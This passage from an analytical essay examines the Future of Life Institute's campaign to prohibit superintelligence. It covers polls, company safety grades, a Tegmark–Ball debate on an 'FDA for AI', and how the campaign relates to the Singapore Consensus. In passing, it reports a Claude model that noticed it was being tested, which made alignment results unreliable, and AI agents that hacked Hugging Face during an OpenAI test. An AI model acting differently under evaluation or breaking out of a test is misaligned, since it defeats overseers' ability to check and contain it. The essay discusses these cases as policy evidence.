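FLI wants far more from governments than an incident channel. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, it published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio and Russell, but the leading developers did not pause. FLI has since asked for conditions that developers would have to meet before proceeding, rather than a pause of fixed length.

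The Singapore Consensus, which Tegmark helped plan, sets no such conditions and does not address FLI's main demand, a prohibition on superintelligence. Its contributors left out policy research and hoped that a trusted AI ecosystem would give "maximal space for innovation".

### From a pause to a prohibition

When FLI published safety grades for AI companies in July 2025, Tegmark argued in the announcement that the only solution was "legally binding safety standards like we have for medicine, food and airplanes". Three months later, FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until two conditions were met. The first is a "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and stay under control, and the second is strong support from the public.

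The statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to the definition in the Consensus. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the press release for the launch (FLI's website gives it a later date), uses a looser definition, with "most" in place of "essentially all". In a law, a system that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and legal reasoning but couldn't run a company might be legal under only one of these wordings.

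The statement had more than 15,000 signatures on 22 October 2025, the day the Future of Life Institute released it. The highest published count, on the institute's list of open letters, is 134,015, though that figure may be some months old. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The number and variety of signatories show that the idea has broad appeal, but the list isn't a survey of scientific opinion.

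FLI cites polls as evidence of public opinion. Hardin reports that 64% of Americans in one poll thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, while 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark turned the 5% figure into a claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because the other 95% would also include people who were unsure or wanted only light regulation. The 64% figure is a better measure of public opinion and is still a large majority.

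FLI widened its campaign in March 2026 with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose endorsers include trade unions, religious groups and actors. Its principles cover human control, concentration of power, children's attachment to chatbots and companies' legal liability. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) tested these principles on 1,004 likely American voters. In the poll, 69% supported a prohibition on superintelligence with much the same conditions as the October statement, and 9% opposed it. Asked to choose between two visions of AI, 80% chose the "pro-human" one. That result is less informative, because the description of that vision included protection for children and strong privacy rights, which few people would vote against.

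FLI also grades the companies. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On existential safety, no company scored above D+, and six of the nine got an F. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. This finding helps FLI's case more than the grades do, because the grades depend on which indicators FLI chose, while the withdrawn commitments show fairly directly why FLI wants laws.

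In September, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, responded to a week of speeches about AI at the UN General Assembly. He welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but wanted every country to take four measures immediately:

- license AI companies, which would have to guarantee safety both before they develop a system and before they release it
- make companies liable for harm, and executives criminally liable if the harm is significant
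- halt the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help build better AI systems
- shut companies that can't meet basic safety requirements out of the market.

These demands are closer to a draft law than the October statement was, and they don't depend on a scientific consensus or a public mandate.

### Tegmark's comparison with drug approval

Tegmark explained how a prohibition might work in a November 2025 debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In the transcript Shapira published, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball began by arguing that a law would have to define superintelligence. He expected any definition to cover systems that people would want, such as an AI that solved the open problems of mathematics and sped up science.

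Tegmark replied that the law doesn't need to define superintelligence. It could require a company to convince an "FDA for AI", modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, that its system wouldn't help terrorists make biological weapons or escape human control. Drug companies already run clinical trials, measure the benefits and side effects, and submit the results to experts with no financial stake in the product. The AI company would likewise have to produce the evidence, but could choose how to do so.

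His example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that he wrongly said had left more than a hundred thousand American babies without arms or legs. The FDA withheld approval, and most of the roughly 10,000 affected babies were born in other countries. The true story supports his argument better than his version, because a regulator that required evidence before sale spared the United States most of the harm.

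Ball pointed out that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system instead of a ban. An AI regulator could license a superintelligence that met its standards even if many scientists still had doubts. It could also do so against most voters' wishes, since drug regulators don't need public buy-in to approve a medicine. The comparison with drug regulation supports something like the statement's first condition but not its second.

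Ball's objection about testing is harder to answer. He argued that researchers can't find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building large parts of it, and that under a prohibition only an officially approved group could do that, giving it a dangerous monopoly. In an exchange collected by Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball said he would have kept quiet about a statement that opposed superintelligence forever, but the "until" clause bothered him. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed, replied that whoever wrote the statement had probably meant that clause as a concession to people like Ball.

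Drug companies deal with the testing problem by starting with animals and small groups of volunteers. A small trial is less reassuring if the product might break out of it. Aguirre's statement followed a case like this from the summer of 2026, in which AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test by OpenAI. Approval before release would have come too late to prevent that, which is a good reason to require a licence before development as well. But it's unclear what evidence a company could offer about a system it hasn't built yet.

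Ball also expected established businesses to capture a powerful AI regulator and use it to block competition, for instance by demanding proof that a model wouldn't eliminate jobs. He preferred to let courts deal with harms and to write standards after people had some experience with the technology. Tegmark asked whom a company would pay if everyone were dead. Ball accepted that lawsuits are a poor remedy for catastrophes and wanted to control the physical steps that lead to them, such as orders for synthetic DNA. This works for a pandemic, where somebody has to make the virus. It is much less clear which physical step could be controlled to stop a superintelligence, and here the two men disagree mainly because they differ on how likely such a system is to escape control.

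Others objected that the October statement was vague. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter. Tegmark answered that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to put into practice. I think most readers would agree that both are right, since a movement can start without a definition but an inspector needs one to enforce a law.

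Mowshowitz, who signed the October statement, defends it as a way for people to discover how many others share their opposition. But he now regrets having welcomed the 2023 letter, because opponents have used it for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, including people who never wanted a pause.

### Whether the Consensus could meet the first condition

The Singapore Consensus lists problems that its contributors, who come from rival countries and companies, agree need research. This is nearly the opposite of the "broad scientific consensus" that would lift the prohibition, because calling for the research suggests that the contributors think the problems are still unsolved.

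In the 2026 edition, for example, Bengio and colleagues report that when Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested one of Anthropic's Claude models, the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo couldn't treat the results as reliable evidence of alignment. This also complicates Tegmark's comparison, because a drug doesn't behave differently in a clinical trial. An FDA for AI would need test methods that researchers don't yet have, and part of the Consensus lists them. It also recommends studying effects on users' mental health through cautious, gradual releases, as in clinical trials.

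Even if a later edition reported that researchers had solved the problem of control, the October statement doesn't specify who would decide whether a consensus existed or how many dissenters would prevent one. The Singapore procedure of comments and revisions without a vote is adequate for a research agenda, but it would be a weak basis for allowing superintelligence. Tegmark also wants judges with no money at stake, which would rule out the Exchange because contributors to the 2026 edition include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

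Another difficulty is that the first condition requires a consensus that development "will be done" safely, which depends on what companies do as well as on what scientists know. The condition could therefore remain unmet even if the whole Singapore research agenda succeeded. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives weren't enough to make companies act.

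### What FLI can draw from the Consensus

The Consensus is more useful to FLI as evidence that nobody is ready to build superintelligence. The 2026 edition acknowledges that current science "does not adequately cover some severe risks" and that investment in AI capabilities still outpaces work on safety. At least five of the nine companies in FLI's index had staff among the contributors, so these admissions should persuade a sceptical legislator more than the same statements from FLI would.

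The Singapore Consensus also supports a premise that Tegmark used against Ball, that scientists broadly agree the control problem remains unsolved. But the case for a prohibition also requires that superintelligence be likely enough, and dangerous enough, to justify giving up its possible benefits for a while. The contributors reached no agreement on either point.

The conclusion of the 2026 edition comes closest to FLI's politics. Bengio and colleagues reject the idea of AI as an adversarial race between global powers and want "robust policies" to accompany technical work. Their criticism is milder than FLI's because they warn only that racing may harm everyone if it involves cutting corners on risk management, which leaves room for developing AI quickly but carefully. The policies they describe mostly concern transparency and reporting, along with stronger accountability for developers.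 Stronger accountability could include FLI's liability proposals, but also much weaker ones.

FLI may need the research on recursive self-improvement. Bengio and colleagues want ways to measure how much AI research AI systems now do themselves, such as the split of effort between people and machines. They also want secure channels for telling outside authorities about models that companies use internally. A government would need measurements and channels like these to enforce the halt that Aguirre demands. Even the basic measurements still need work, so a government that ordered a halt today would have to rely heavily on the companies' own accounts.

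FLI's call for a prohibition is easier to reconcile with the phrase about "maximal space for innovation" than it seems. Tegmark told Ball that AI development could branch into controllable tools and superintelligence, and that he was happy for society to regulate tools such as AlphaFold and self-driving cars in the traditional way, by learning from mistakes. FLI and the Consensus can both favour innovation in that sense. FLI would exclude superintelligence from the space for innovation, and the Consensus doesn't discuss whether to include it.

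FLI has made little visible use of these passages. Neither Hardin's release nor Aguirre's UN statement mentions the Consensus, although Aguirre wrote about international action on AI only two months after the second edition came out. FLI may cite it in other policy work. My guess is that a long list of research problems is hard to use in a campaign.

### The signatories on the steering committee

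At least four of the 14 members of the 2026 steering committee signed the October statement. Hardin names Bengio and Russell among the signatories, and Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* adds Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Tegmark, a fifth member, almost certainly signed too, since he defended the statement in public, but neither account lists him. Some of the other nine may also have signed.

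The endorsers of the Pro-Human AI Declaration include Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Tegan Maharaj, so at least six of the 14 have backed one or both of these FLI initiatives. They don't all describe the cause as FLI does. Russell said the October statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

Ball, Krishnan and Mowshowitz were criticising FLI's campaigns, not its work in Singapore. A further objection, inferred here rather than taken from a published critic, is that a campaigning organisation that helps write a scientific report may bias it. The organisation could do this without inventing anything, by giving slightly more space to loss of control and slightly less to discrimination, and could later cite the report as a neutral authority. Readers who distrust FLI might also dismiss parts of the report that its staff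 did not work on.

The committee also includes Wan Sie Lee, from Singapore's government, and Chris Meserole, whose Frontier Model Forum represents companies that FLI wants to restrain. They could have objected to anything that read like campaign material. But they are only two of 14 members, and people in their position are more likely to contest an unacceptable sentence than a slight bias in emphasis. There is also some overlap between the campaigners and industry. Zhang, who signed the October statement, is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

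The report's text is a better defence than its committee's membership. The 2026 edition contains no call for a prohibition, even though the committee includes at least six sympathisers, and it gives Tegmark's work on proof less space than the first edition did. Bengio and Russell had public reputations and views long before these meetings, and they more likely support FLI because they agree with it than agree with it because they support it. The organisers could still make the report easier to trust by asking contributors to declare their public positions on AI policy. The list of contributors gives only their affiliations, so a reader can see that Tegmark works for FLI but not that Yao signed its statement.
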